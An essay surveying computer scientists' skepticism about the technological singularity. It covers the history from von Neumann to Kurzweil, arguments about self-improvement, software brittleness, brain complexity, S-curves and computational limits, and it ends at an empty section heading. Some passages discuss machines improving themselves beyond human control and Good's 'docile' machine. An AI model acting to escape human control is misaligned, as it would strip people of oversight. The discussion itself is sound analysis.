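# Skepticism Among Computer Scientists About the Technological Singularity

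## What the claim says and where it came from, 1958 to 2005

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which technology advances beyond human control or understanding and people no longer shape events. Most people who expect it think machine intelligence will cause it. They reason that once machines do science and engineering better than people can, they will design their own successors, which will design better ones still, and people will fall behind permanently. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in the 1960s and named it the "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present meaning in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide readership with a 2005 book.

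Computer scientists have argued on both sides. Here, a computer scientist is anyone who does research in computing or builds computing systems for a living, at a university or in a company. That includes Vinge, who taught computer science at San Diego State University, and many of his critics. Some of the skeptics' best arguments and evidence came from outside the field. Philosophers debated whether a machine could think, economists measured how much research each new advance takes, and physicists joined the debate over growth curves. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the skeptics into weak and strong. Weak skeptics are willing to forecast technology decades ahead but expect progress to follow a different curve. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully forecast that far. Either kind may still expect machines to surpass people one day while doubting that the singularity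 is possible, or that it is near.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a long tribute to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who did much to found computing and who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops being well-behaved, as when a constant is divided by a number that shrinks toward zero. Von Neumann borrowed the term to describe a break in history.

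The remark is one sentence of paraphrase in a 49-page tribute, with no mention of thinking machines, no date and no mechanism. The idea of ever-faster progress was not new either. Fisher and Severini trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". Adams later expected progress to become in effect infinitely fast by 2025 at the latest.

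Good (1962) supplied the mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would develop explosively, far faster than it ever had, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

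He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and similar work, though he thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling. In a footnote he considered whether a brain with too many neurons might have insurmountable organizational problems, as some businesses and countries do. An editor of the volume added a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. Skeptics later developed both worries at length.

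*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the version of the claim that people quote. It opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

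Vinge used the term "singularity" in print in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In the key passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the center of a black hole, which nobody outside can see into. He also complained, as a novelist, that writers could no longer set a realistic story more than a century ahead without including a nuclear war to slow things down.

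Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He did not believe that anyone could prevent it by a ban, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage that a ban would only hand to somebody else. Good had hoped for a docile machine, but Vinge thought that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In his view, von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity.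 Without it, he wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Kurzweil (2005) started from the long history of technology and treated the thinking machine as one of its products. *The Singularity Is Near* describes the singularity as a period when technological change becomes so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Fisher and Severini report that he placed this period in the mid-2040s. He expected growth to stay finite and to look like a rupture only to "unenhanced biological humanity", because everyone else would by then have merged with the machines.

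### Three premises, and how to deny each one

The philosopher David Chalmers later laid the argument out step by step so that an opponent could see exactly what there was to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that there will be AI at human level, that people or machines will soon extend it beyond the most intelligent human, and that it will soon after that be as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He left the timing loose, with centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he allowed for disasters or a deliberate halt. His argument stops at superintelligence, a machine far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The singularity in its usual sense adds a consequence for people. Put together, the claim has three premises:

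1. Machines can reach some critical level of ability, usually the level at which they design machines as well as people do.
2. Past that level, improvement sustains itself.
3. It continues until people no longer matter to what happens next.

A skeptic needs to break only one of them, and can accept the other two.

The oldest objections are to the premise that machines can reach the critical level. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose both argued that no computational machine could reproduce human thought. The philosopher John Searle argued that even a perfect imitation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers replied to Dreyfus and Penrose that the machine need not be an ordinary computer. If brains exploit some unusual physical process, as Penrose holds, engineers might exploit it too. He answered Searle by counting only what a system does, since a machine that produces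 superintelligent work will change the world whether or not anything inside it understands the work. Searle could still be right about minds, but his argument loses most of its force as an objection to the singularity. Vinge's version of the claim could survive even if machines never reached the critical level, because two of his four routes to superintelligence involve enhancing people.

Most of the technical argument has been about self-sustaining improvement, and Good's inference is short. If people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it is a better designer than they are, so it can design something better than the best machine people can design. Since people designed it, it can design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the next machine. Even if all of this is true, it does not follow that intelligence explodes, because the reasoning does not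 establish how large each step is or how long it takes. If one generation adds ten points on some scale, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on with each gain half the last, every machine is better than its maker but the total gain never reaches twenty.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Hutter repeats Chalmers's list of ways the loop might stall. Intelligence may have an upper limit, the first machines may fall just short of being able to improve themselves, or returns may diminish. The machines may also reach a design that no small change improves, even though better designs exist. Hutter nonetheless thought that a lack of will to go through with a singularity was the most likely thing to stop it, and he did not think even that was very likely. Vinge had imagined a different failure, in which hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because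 nobody could automate the increasingly complicated work of designing it. People would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up, and people would probably look back on the period as a golden age.

The founding figures disagree about whether people would cease to matter. Only Vinge declared the human era over. Von Neumann spoke of an end to human affairs in their known form, which is a weaker claim. Good hoped humans would keep control, and Kurzweil insisted that civilization would remain human because humans would become part of the machinery. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, describes the singularity as a break after which "our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents", which implies that human conduct would still matter a great deal.

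Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found three elements in every careful account of the singularity: acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden discusses, accepts the first two but rejects discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, superintelligence would be one more step in a long series of increasingly complex systems, and no more important than the earlier ones.

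### What "complex" means

Both sides appeal to complexity, and they use the word for at least three different things.

One sense of complexity is the number of parts and connections in the machine. Good estimated that the human cerebral cortex has ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred branches each, and Kurzweil put the connections in the whole brain at a hundred trillion. Good was worried about this kind of complexity in oversized brains, whose many parts might be impossible to organize.

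Another is how much somebody must understand to build the machine. Good wrote in 1965 that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require knowing more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. Vinge's story of hardware leveling off also depends on understanding, because the designers in it fail to keep up with the design. But a trained network can end up far more intricate than anything its makers understand. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, and three years earlier he had suggested training a machine much as one brings up a baby, by demonstration and reward. Kurzweil made a related point about evolution. By his figure, the genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans is only a few hundred thousand bytes of information, which is very little for so large an effect.

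Computational complexity is the study of how fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. This growth rate is a property of the problem, so it is the same for any person or machine trying to solve it. If each added appointment doubles the work in a scheduling task, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more appointments in the same time. The editor's note about intractable problems in Good's 1962 chapter contains a loosely similar idea.

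An argument that holds for one of these meanings may fail for another. The brain is intricate, but people may not need to understand all of it before they can build something as capable. Designing a better machine may be tractable even though some other problems are not.

### Exponential growth, S-curves and diminishing returns

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double in number every few days. After months they cover less than one percent of a lake, so the lake's owner goes on vacation. Seven more doublings multiply the pads by 128, and he comes home to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Kurzweil thinks experts constantly make the owner's mistake, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. In his best real example, biochemists in 1990 had spent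 a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it within fifteen years. They would have been right if the pace had stayed constant.

Runaway growth goes beyond exponential growth because each gain makes the next one come sooner without outside help. Chalmers quotes an argument that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, so speed would pass every finite level within that time. Chalmers and Hutter both accept that physics rules out infinite speed, but they think present machines are so far below the physical limits that the process could go a very long way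 before reaching them.

An S-curve begins like an exponential, then slows and flattens at a limit. One common reason for the slowing is diminishing returns, where each additional unit of effort yields less than the one before. Diminishing returns do not stop growth by themselves, because more effort can make up for them. Fisher and Severini cite economists' estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. At that rate, keeping a steady pace of discovery requires doubling research effort over the same period. Much later, economists and AI researchers wrote growth equations that address whether machines could supply the extra effort themselves.

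Kurzweil built his theory out of S-curves. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that any particular method, or paradigm, gives exponential growth only until it exhausts its potential, and then another takes over. His evidence was a plot of speed per thousand dollars for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines ran successively on mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was the fifth paradigm, and he expected it to end by 2019 and a sixth to replace it. Growth had also sped up as paradigms changed, from a doubling every three years before 1950 to a doubling every year by 2001. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he described the pattern as a cascade of S-curves, which innovation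 turns into one continuing exponential. He expected the next curve to arrive on time because each generation of tools helps to build the following one and because success attracts money.

For computing hardware, this is a serious argument. Five quite different technologies succeeded one another without a visible pause, and anyone who had predicted the end of progress from the limits of the vacuum tube would have been badly wrong. The argument is weaker when Kurzweil extends the same law to biological evolution and to technology in general, because somebody has to choose which events count as milestones. Hutter, who is sympathetic to the subject, says of such plots that "one has to be wary of data selection".

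The physicist Theodore Modis, some of whose data Kurzweil used, argued that the cascade may be the lower half of one larger S-curve, and that nobody can tell from the lower half. Kurzweil replied, according to Fisher and Severini, that he and Modis disagreed only about how long the leveling off would take. That concedes more than it seems to, because whether a singularity comes first depends on when growth levels off. But Modis cannot reliably find the top of the curve either. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and got a ceiling of about 72 percent of the population, which he offered only as a rough indication. About twenty years later, use in the United States was around 92 percent and still rising.

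Kurzweil's data on 49 machines track the price of computation, but the first premise is about ability, so even a perfect hardware forecast would not establish as much as he needed. Chalmers, who took the intelligence explosion more seriously than most philosophers did, thought hardware trends were a poor guide for this reason. He saw software as the bottleneck because somebody still had to find the right algorithms, and as of 2010 he thought no one had come close.

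## Software and the brain as obstacles, 2000 to 2012

Others saw software as the bottleneck before Chalmers did. That complaint entered the singularity debate in 2000, after Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April issue of *Wired*. Joy had read Kurzweil and believed enough of it to be frightened. He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough for intelligent robots, and that robots able to copy themselves would soon follow. He also worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which means building devices at the scale of molecules. Only large governments could build nuclear weapons, because the materials were rare and the work was expensive, but Joy feared that small groups could misuse the new technologies.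 He asked researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, agreed with Joy about the hardware. He thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, and he did not think it irrational to wonder what such a machine could do. But he doubted that anyone would know how to program it. Somebody would have to write the software that started computers designing their own successors, and Lanier saw no sign that people could. His colleagues answered that computers would somehow become smart by themselves and write that software.

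### Brittle software

Around 1990, Lanier had a program that indexed all his files in about an hour so that he could search them by content. By 2000 he had a laptop that was better in every respect, but the same job ran overnight. He called this a "reverse Moore's Law", in which software gets slower and more bloated as processors get faster.

He gave several causes. In many computing jobs, the work grows faster than the data. A program that compares every file with every other does four times the work when the number of files doubles, and about a million times the work when it grows a thousandfold. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. The capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of their connections to processors, so data had to wait to be read.

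Lanier most often blamed what he called brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends." One wrong character can stop a program, while a bridge with one bad bolt usually stays up. As a program grows, more of it consists of old code written for other purposes, and programmers spend more time on small incompatibilities between the pieces. Planning ahead would help, but it takes time and mostly benefits somebody else, so programmers take shortcuts. Lanier suspected that this might happen even if machines wrote the code. *The Gory Antigora*, his 2006 essay in Cato Unbound, calls software the only brittle informational structure people have ever known.

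The laptop is weak evidence. Lanier's disk held far more files in 2000 than in 1990, so the program had more to do, and he admitted that he was not being entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. A 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, which Kurzweil later used against his critics, provides better evidence. It described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003, a roughly 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Software can therefore improve faster than hardware on an exactly stated problem. Lanier's complaint is stronger for large systems that serve many purposes at once, where no single number measures progress.

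Lanier thought that everything depended on whether software is unwieldy because people are bad at writing it or because of its nature. "No Silver Bullet" (1986) was the standard treatment of that question. Its author, Fred Brooks, had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. He divided the difficulties of programming into essential ones, which belong to the task, and accidental ones, which come from the tools. A payroll program, for example, has to handle every tax rule, exemption and pay grade that applies, whatever language it is written in. Accidental difficulties include a clumsy language or a long wait to find out whether a program runs. Brooks thought that the great advances of the past, including high-level programming languages, had mostly removed accidental difficulties, and that fewer and fewer of these remained.

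He supported this with arithmetic. If a share *a* of the work is accidental, eliminating it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). Removing half the work doubles output, but a tenfold gain requires at least nine tenths of the work to be accidental, and Brooks did not believe that it was. He concluded that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He also thought software's progress seemed strangely slow only because hardware had improved faster than any other technology in history.

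Brooks made no claim about the singularity, and his argument only partly supports Lanier. It explains why faster processors do little to make large programs easier to build, since processor speed mostly affects the accidental part of the difficulty. But Brooks was writing about tools that help people program. He thought the hard part was deciding exactly what a program should do, and a machine that designed programs as well as people do would take over that part too. The essential complexity would remain, but the machine might work through it much faster. Brooks's argument therefore applies much more to how people build the first such machine than to what happens afterward.

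Lanier also found a tentative sign in biology that the difficulty was intrinsic. Living things, like computers, are built in layers, and the layers that change quickly never change very much. Germs adapt to a new drug within a few years but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. Programmers can write a new web applet in an afternoon, but it will look much like the others. Some of his colleagues imagined a neural network that would grow until it had a moment of insight and rewrote the ordinary operating system it ran on. Lanier knew of no fast-changing layer that had ever done anything like that.

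Kurzweil replied on Edge that evolution speeds up because each stage produces better methods for the next. The main animal body plans took tens of millions of years to appear, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide Web took only a few years. But Lanier had said that quick changes are shallow, and Kurzweil's examples do not settle how deep the changes were. His reply about algorithms was stronger. The connections between neurons work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet the brain works in real time by doing many things at once. The steep growth in the computation that some problems require therefore cannot by itself rule out a machine with human abilities, though it could still limit machines designed to go far beyond them.

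Kurzweil also corrected Lanier's claim that he expected the great change in about 2020. That was when he expected a thousand dollars to buy enough hardware to emulate a brain. He expected the software, which Lanier thought nobody knew how to write, around 2030, and the singularity in perhaps 2040 or 2050.

### Who debugs the debugger?

James Bach, a professional software tester, applied the same worry to self-improvement. On Satisfice, his company's website, he wrote that only people who were not testers could have come up with the idea of the singularity. A program redesigning itself would make mistakes, as every designer does, and Bach saw no reason to expect a narrow intelligence to do the job well. Finding the mistakes in so sophisticated a program would take a more masterful one, which would have bugs that only a still better program could find, and so on without end. Bach predicted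 that the singularity would run into a "Complexity Barrier". He argued that technology breaks down more often as it becomes more complex, and he expected the resources needed to keep it working to approach infinity.

The regress depends on the assumption that a checker must be more capable than the thing it checks, which is often false. Someone who could never factor a very large number can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. A poor chess player can tell that a new chess program is better than the old one by having them play a thousand games and counting the wins. A program could likewise improve itself by testing each new version against the last and keeping the winner. Bach also had no measurement of how fast the cost of reliability rises. Airliners became both much more complex and much safer during the twentieth century.

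Bach made a better point about what to test, comparing machines that fool people into thinking them smart to a Ferrari carved out of wax. Everyone can tell wax from metal because engineers know how a Ferrari works, but nobody has a comparable specification for intelligence, and winning at chess is no evidence that a computer can help with a tax return. A program that keeps whichever version scores higher will get better at the tests, but the tests may leave out something important. Lanier similarly doubted the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. If the judge fails, the computer may have become smarter, or the judge may have become less demanding. Lanier had seen people borrow money they did not need because credit-rating software would give them a higher score for it.

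This is a good reason to distrust a machine that has redesigned itself, but a weaker reason to think that no such machine will exist, because a badly tested machine can still be powerful. Bach seems to have allowed for that possibility. In the comments under his post on Satisfice, he hoped for a gradual singularity, slowed by many small reliability problems, that would give people time to adjust.

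### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later founded an institute for brain research, made the case against Kurzweil's timetable in October 2011 with his colleague Mark Greaves. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be a very long time coming. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, an analysis by a group that studies AI forecasts, lays out the argument in steps, which come down to these:

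1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. None of these is likely to succeed by 2045, because the necessary knowledge is not growing fast enough.

Almost nobody disputes the first step, and Kurzweil himself had given software a separate timeline. The argument depends on the third step, and Allen and Greaves gave two reasons for it. The first is that science advances irregularly. Neuroscientists discovered at unpredictable times that connections between neurons strengthen with use, that parts of the cortex are organized in columns, and that adult brains can rewire themselves, and each discovery made them rethink ideas they had considered settled. Irregular progress is hard to forecast, but it could bring the singularity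 early as easily as late.

The other reason is the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they usually find that they need more specialized knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it, so each advance leaves more work to do than the one before. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves as writing that understanding the neural structure of the brain "is getting harder as we learn more," because closer study keeps turning up more variation among neurons. They saw no sign that brain science was improving exponentially, as computer chips had been, and thought the brake explained why.

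Whether the brake delays the singularity past 2045 depends on how quickly the work gets harder and how much of it remains, and they estimated neither. Extra researchers can make up for the increasing difficulty, and if engineers need only a few more steps, even a strong brake will not delay them for long. AI Impacts made much the same criticism. Without comparable measures of progress in neuroscience and AI, slow progress is not enough to rule out a singularity by 2045, and other experts disagreed about how slow progress was. The economists' later estimate of falling research productivity quantified this kind of slowing.

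Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, began by complaining that Allen did not seem to have read the book whose title he was parodying. Of Kurzweil's work, the article cited only the 2001 essay on accelerating returns. Kurzweil wrote that he had since answered a list of standard criticisms, including that Moore's law would end, that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. The complaint may be fair, but it does not address Allen's argument. Kurzweil's substantive defense was an estimate of how complicated the brain's design is.

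### How much information specifies a brain

The human genome has about three billion base pairs, the chemical "letters" of DNA. Each carries two bits of information, so the whole genome comes to roughly 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetition, with one sequence occurring hundreds of thousands of times. In his reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil calculated that only 23 million bytes of useful information remain once the repetition is removed. He pointed out that this is less than Microsoft Word, which Lanier had singled out as an example of bad software. By 2010, Kurzweil had raised his estimate for the compressed genome to about 50 million bytes, in a passage discussed by The NESS (2010), the website of a skeptics' society. He assigned half of that to the brain and considered that half equivalent to about a million lines of code.

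Kurzweil estimated that a list of the brain's 100 trillion connections would contain a million times more information than the genome, so the genome cannot specify the connections one by one. He concluded that it specifies a set of processes that begin with a good deal of randomness and then organize themselves as the person encounters the world. An engineer would only have to find those processes, and running them would produce the intricate connections.

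This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the brain has too many parts for people ever to design one, and it rules out the idea that every circuit needs its own blueprint. Kurzweil claimed only that the genome limits how much design there is to discover. Critics sometimes took him to mean that scientists could work out the brain's design by reading the genome, but he denied this, and The NESS reported that he and his critic, the biologist PZ Myers, agreed that it was impossible.

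Kurzweil's estimate answers an objection about the number of parts in a brain, but Allen and Greaves's complexity brake concerns the effort of understanding them. Even a short description can be very hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 200 million different files of 25 million bytes, and knowing that one of them describes a brain is almost no help in finding it. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, yet people watched the sky for thousands of years before discovering it. The genome also leaves out a great deal that a designer would have to supply. It works inside a living cell, where chemistry folds the proteins without further instructions, and the brain it helps to build then learns for twenty years. A million lines of code may be enough if the program has all of that to run on.

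Kurzweil's approach also depended on understanding the brain. He told Lanier on Edge that nobody would program intelligence link by link, and that an evolutionary search alone would not be enough because it would get stuck. He proposed working out the methods of the brain's several hundred regions and building machines that use them. He had some grounds for optimism, since researchers had simulated about fifteen regions of the auditory system, and the simulations performed much like people on standard hearing tests. In 2002 he called it conservative to expect a detailed model of the whole brain within twenty-five years. If the complexity brake is real, it applies directly to this plan.

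### Copying or building a mind without understanding it

Lincoln Cannon, a writer who favors using technology to enhance human beings, gave Allen and Greaves a different answer the day after their article appeared online.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can model a system they do not understand. Brain scanners were improving exponentially, and if that continued, he expected a sufficiently detailed scan to yield a working model of a human brain within the century. He thought the model would think, unless there is something magical about carbon. Kurzweil (2000) had described the same shortcut, writing that a copyist would need to understand the brain's local processes but not how they all fit together. He imagined a copy of his own brain, made in 2035, that would act as if it were Ray Kurzweil.

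Allen and Greaves had anticipated this with a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. They argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the modeler also has to know how the parts work together. Evidence from a roundworm with only 302 neurons supported their argument. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but twenty-five years later nobody had turned it into a simulation that behaved like the worm. The diagram recorded which neurons were connected, but not how strongly, or what each one did with the signals it received.

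Cannon accepted that a model must capture what the brain does over time, and suggested that functional magnetic resonance imaging might supply this. That method tracks blood flow, and a single point in the image usually covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it fell far short of what he needed. His objection still somewhat weakens Allen and Greaves's claim that nobody could create the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, because learning how each type of neuron responds to its inputs is a large task but a much smaller one than arriving at a theory of cognition. Bach's testing problem also applies to brain emulation. He told one commenter on Satisfice that anybody who claimed to have emulated a brain would first need something like a specification of the human mind to test it against. For a copy of one particular person, though, the original could serve as the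 specification.

Allen and Greaves's argument was weakest on the remaining route, building an intelligence from scratch. They thought AI research was far from its goal and subject to the same brake. Programs of the time had narrow abilities. For example, a medical system with detailed knowledge of the body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. But natural selection involves no understanding, and it produced brains. A search through possible designs, guided by data, might also find one that works without anyone knowing why. Engineers later built very capable AI by training networks in this way, with no theory of the brain.

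In 2000 the prospects for such a search looked poor. After taking part in more than a decade of research on evolving software, Lanier had seen some impressive isolated results but nothing that made software better in general. He thought blind evolution was good at optimizing and bad at strategy, since it had produced feet, fins and claws but not the wheel. Kurzweil replied on Edge that evolution had produced a species that made wheels. Lanier also noticed that many AI researchers had stopped caring how their programs worked and simply hoped that useful ones would emerge, which he regarded as a surrender. Their approach was closer to the method that succeeded than the careful study of the brain that both Kurzweil and Allen were relying on.

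### Modis and the height of the ceiling

Theodore Modis criticized the growth curves rather than focusing on software or the brain. He was one of five editorial board members whom the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked to review Kurzweil's book in 2005. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) gave as his main objection that every exponential curve that describes real growth is part of some S-curve. The following year he tried to estimate how much growth was left.

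The S-curve Modis (2012) used in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* is the logistic function, in which the growth rate is proportional both to the current level and to the room left below a ceiling. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply this way, because more rabbits produce more young until the grass runs short. The formula is *X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and *a* the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. When it has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*). At 13 percent of the ceiling the gap is about 15 percent, and Modis took this as the point where nobody could still confuse the two curves. By that criterion, a process that still looks exponential is below 13 percent of its ceiling, so the ceiling is at least seven times the present level.

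That gives a minimum for future growth, but an argument against the singularity needs a maximum. Modis got one by asserting that a process below about a tenth of its final size cannot seriously affect society, much as a seedling is vulnerable to rabbits until it has grown a little. He supported this with American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip. In each case he located the "knee", where growth starts to look explosive, at 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling, which leaves room for growth by a factor of 14 at most, an increase he did not think would be alarming.

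Only the minimum follows from the formula, and one of Modis's own examples counts against the maximum. In 1989 the most advanced Intel processor had 1.2 million transistors, roughly a hundredth of one percent of the ceiling he foresaw, and personal computers were already changing how offices worked. The ceiling was also too low. He allowed for at most an eightfold increase over the chips of about 2012, when Intel's largest had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max, a 2023 laptop chip that includes a graphics processor, has 92 billion, about thirty times as many.

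Kurzweil's main defense was that one S-curve succeeds another. Modis replied that the whole series also follows an S-curve, and that product cycles get longer up to its midpoint and shorter after it, so their lengths show how far along the series is. He suggested that someone who loads computers onto trucks might notice the names on the boxes changing three times as often as before and infer that the technology was about 87 percent exhausted. He applied this method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone the longest before being succeeded, and the next two versions had lasted little more than half as long, so he took XP as the midpoint and expected the series to end by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

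Internet use was another of Kurzweil's explosive trends, but Modis expected it to level off. He forecast a ceiling of 72 percent for the United States, which use later passed by about twenty points. He expected the European Union to stay near 67 percent and the rest of the world to climb from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years. He considered that last ceiling temporary, and expected about a decade of slow growth while poorer countries built the infrastructure, followed by a new S-curve. By 2024 about two thirds of all people were online. If all three ceilings had held, the figure would have been below 40 percent.

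Internet use had to level off somewhere because it cannot exceed 100 percent of the population, but the level is hard to predict. Modis's chapter illustrates the difficulty with world population, where the choice of starting date changes the answer more than a hundredfold. His curve is already flattening toward a ceiling of some billions when it is fitted to the years from 1900 to 2009, but it leads to 1.75 trillion people by 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent, when it is fitted to the past two thousand years.

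Some of Modis's criticism of Kurzweil's methods was still sound. Kurzweil had called the growth of the American economy exponential because an exponential correlated very closely with the data. But two straight lines correlate perfectly even if one is nearly flat and the other nearly vertical, he pointed out, so a high correlation does not show that a curve fits. By a stricter statistical test, an S-curve fitted the same data about three times better.

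Modis also argued that societies restrain runaway trends without anyone planning it. Deaths from car accidents in the United States rose steeply until the mid-1920s and then stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for about six decades, although the number of cars kept growing. Forecasts in the 1980s of an AIDS catastrophe there also did not come true. People could see these harms and had time to respond. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense might not give them that time, and they might not want to stop it because they would profit from each step.

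Modis later returned to the question with two more decades of data on what he considers history's great milestones. According to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis saw none. His S-curve put the next one around 2033, and he thought it might well be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

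## Computational complexity as a limit on machine intelligence, 2008 to 2019

Modis estimated his ceilings by fitting curves to past data, and growth soon passed several of them. Limits from computational complexity would be much firmer because they rest on theorems. If the difficulty of designing better minds grows steeply enough, an intelligence explosion could stall even with superb machines doing the designing. Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and former Microsoft computer scientist, argued in 2014 that it would stall, and several computer scientists made related arguments over the next four years.

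### What theorists have proved

Merge sort, a standard sorting method, puts *n* items in order with about *n* × log₂ *n* comparisons. That is about 10,000 comparisons for a thousand items and 20 million for a million, so a list a thousand times longer takes only about two thousand times the work. Theorists have proved that no method based on comparing items can do much better, but merge sort is fast enough for almost any list.

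The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 tours, and twenty allow about 61 quadrillion. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would finish ten cities in less than a millisecond, twenty in about two years and thirty in about 140 trillion years. Better methods avoid most of this work, but on the hardest inputs, every known method that guarantees the shortest tour still takes time that grows exponentially with the number of cities.

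The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gives the standard definitions in *P =? NP* (2017). A problem is in P if a computer can always solve it in a number of steps no greater than the length of the question raised to some fixed power. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check that quickly. For example, someone can prove that a set of cities has a tour under 1,000 kilometers by listing the cities in order, because adding up the distances is easy. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. The traveling salesman problem is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, which would mean that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

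When theorists call a problem hard, they usually mean hard in the worst case, on the most difficult input of each size. A route-planning method that fails on one contrived map in a million fails by this standard, even if it works on every map a delivery company will ever use.

Undecidable problems are worse than hard ones, because no program can solve every case of them even with unlimited time. The best-known example, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, is determining whether any given program will eventually stop.

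Aaronson (2011) argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that efficiency also matters to the older debate about thinking machines. A computer could in principle hold a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of all possible conversations. But the table for even a few minutes of talk would not fit in the observable universe, so the important question is whether a compact, fast program could do the same.

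### Naam's model of self-improvement

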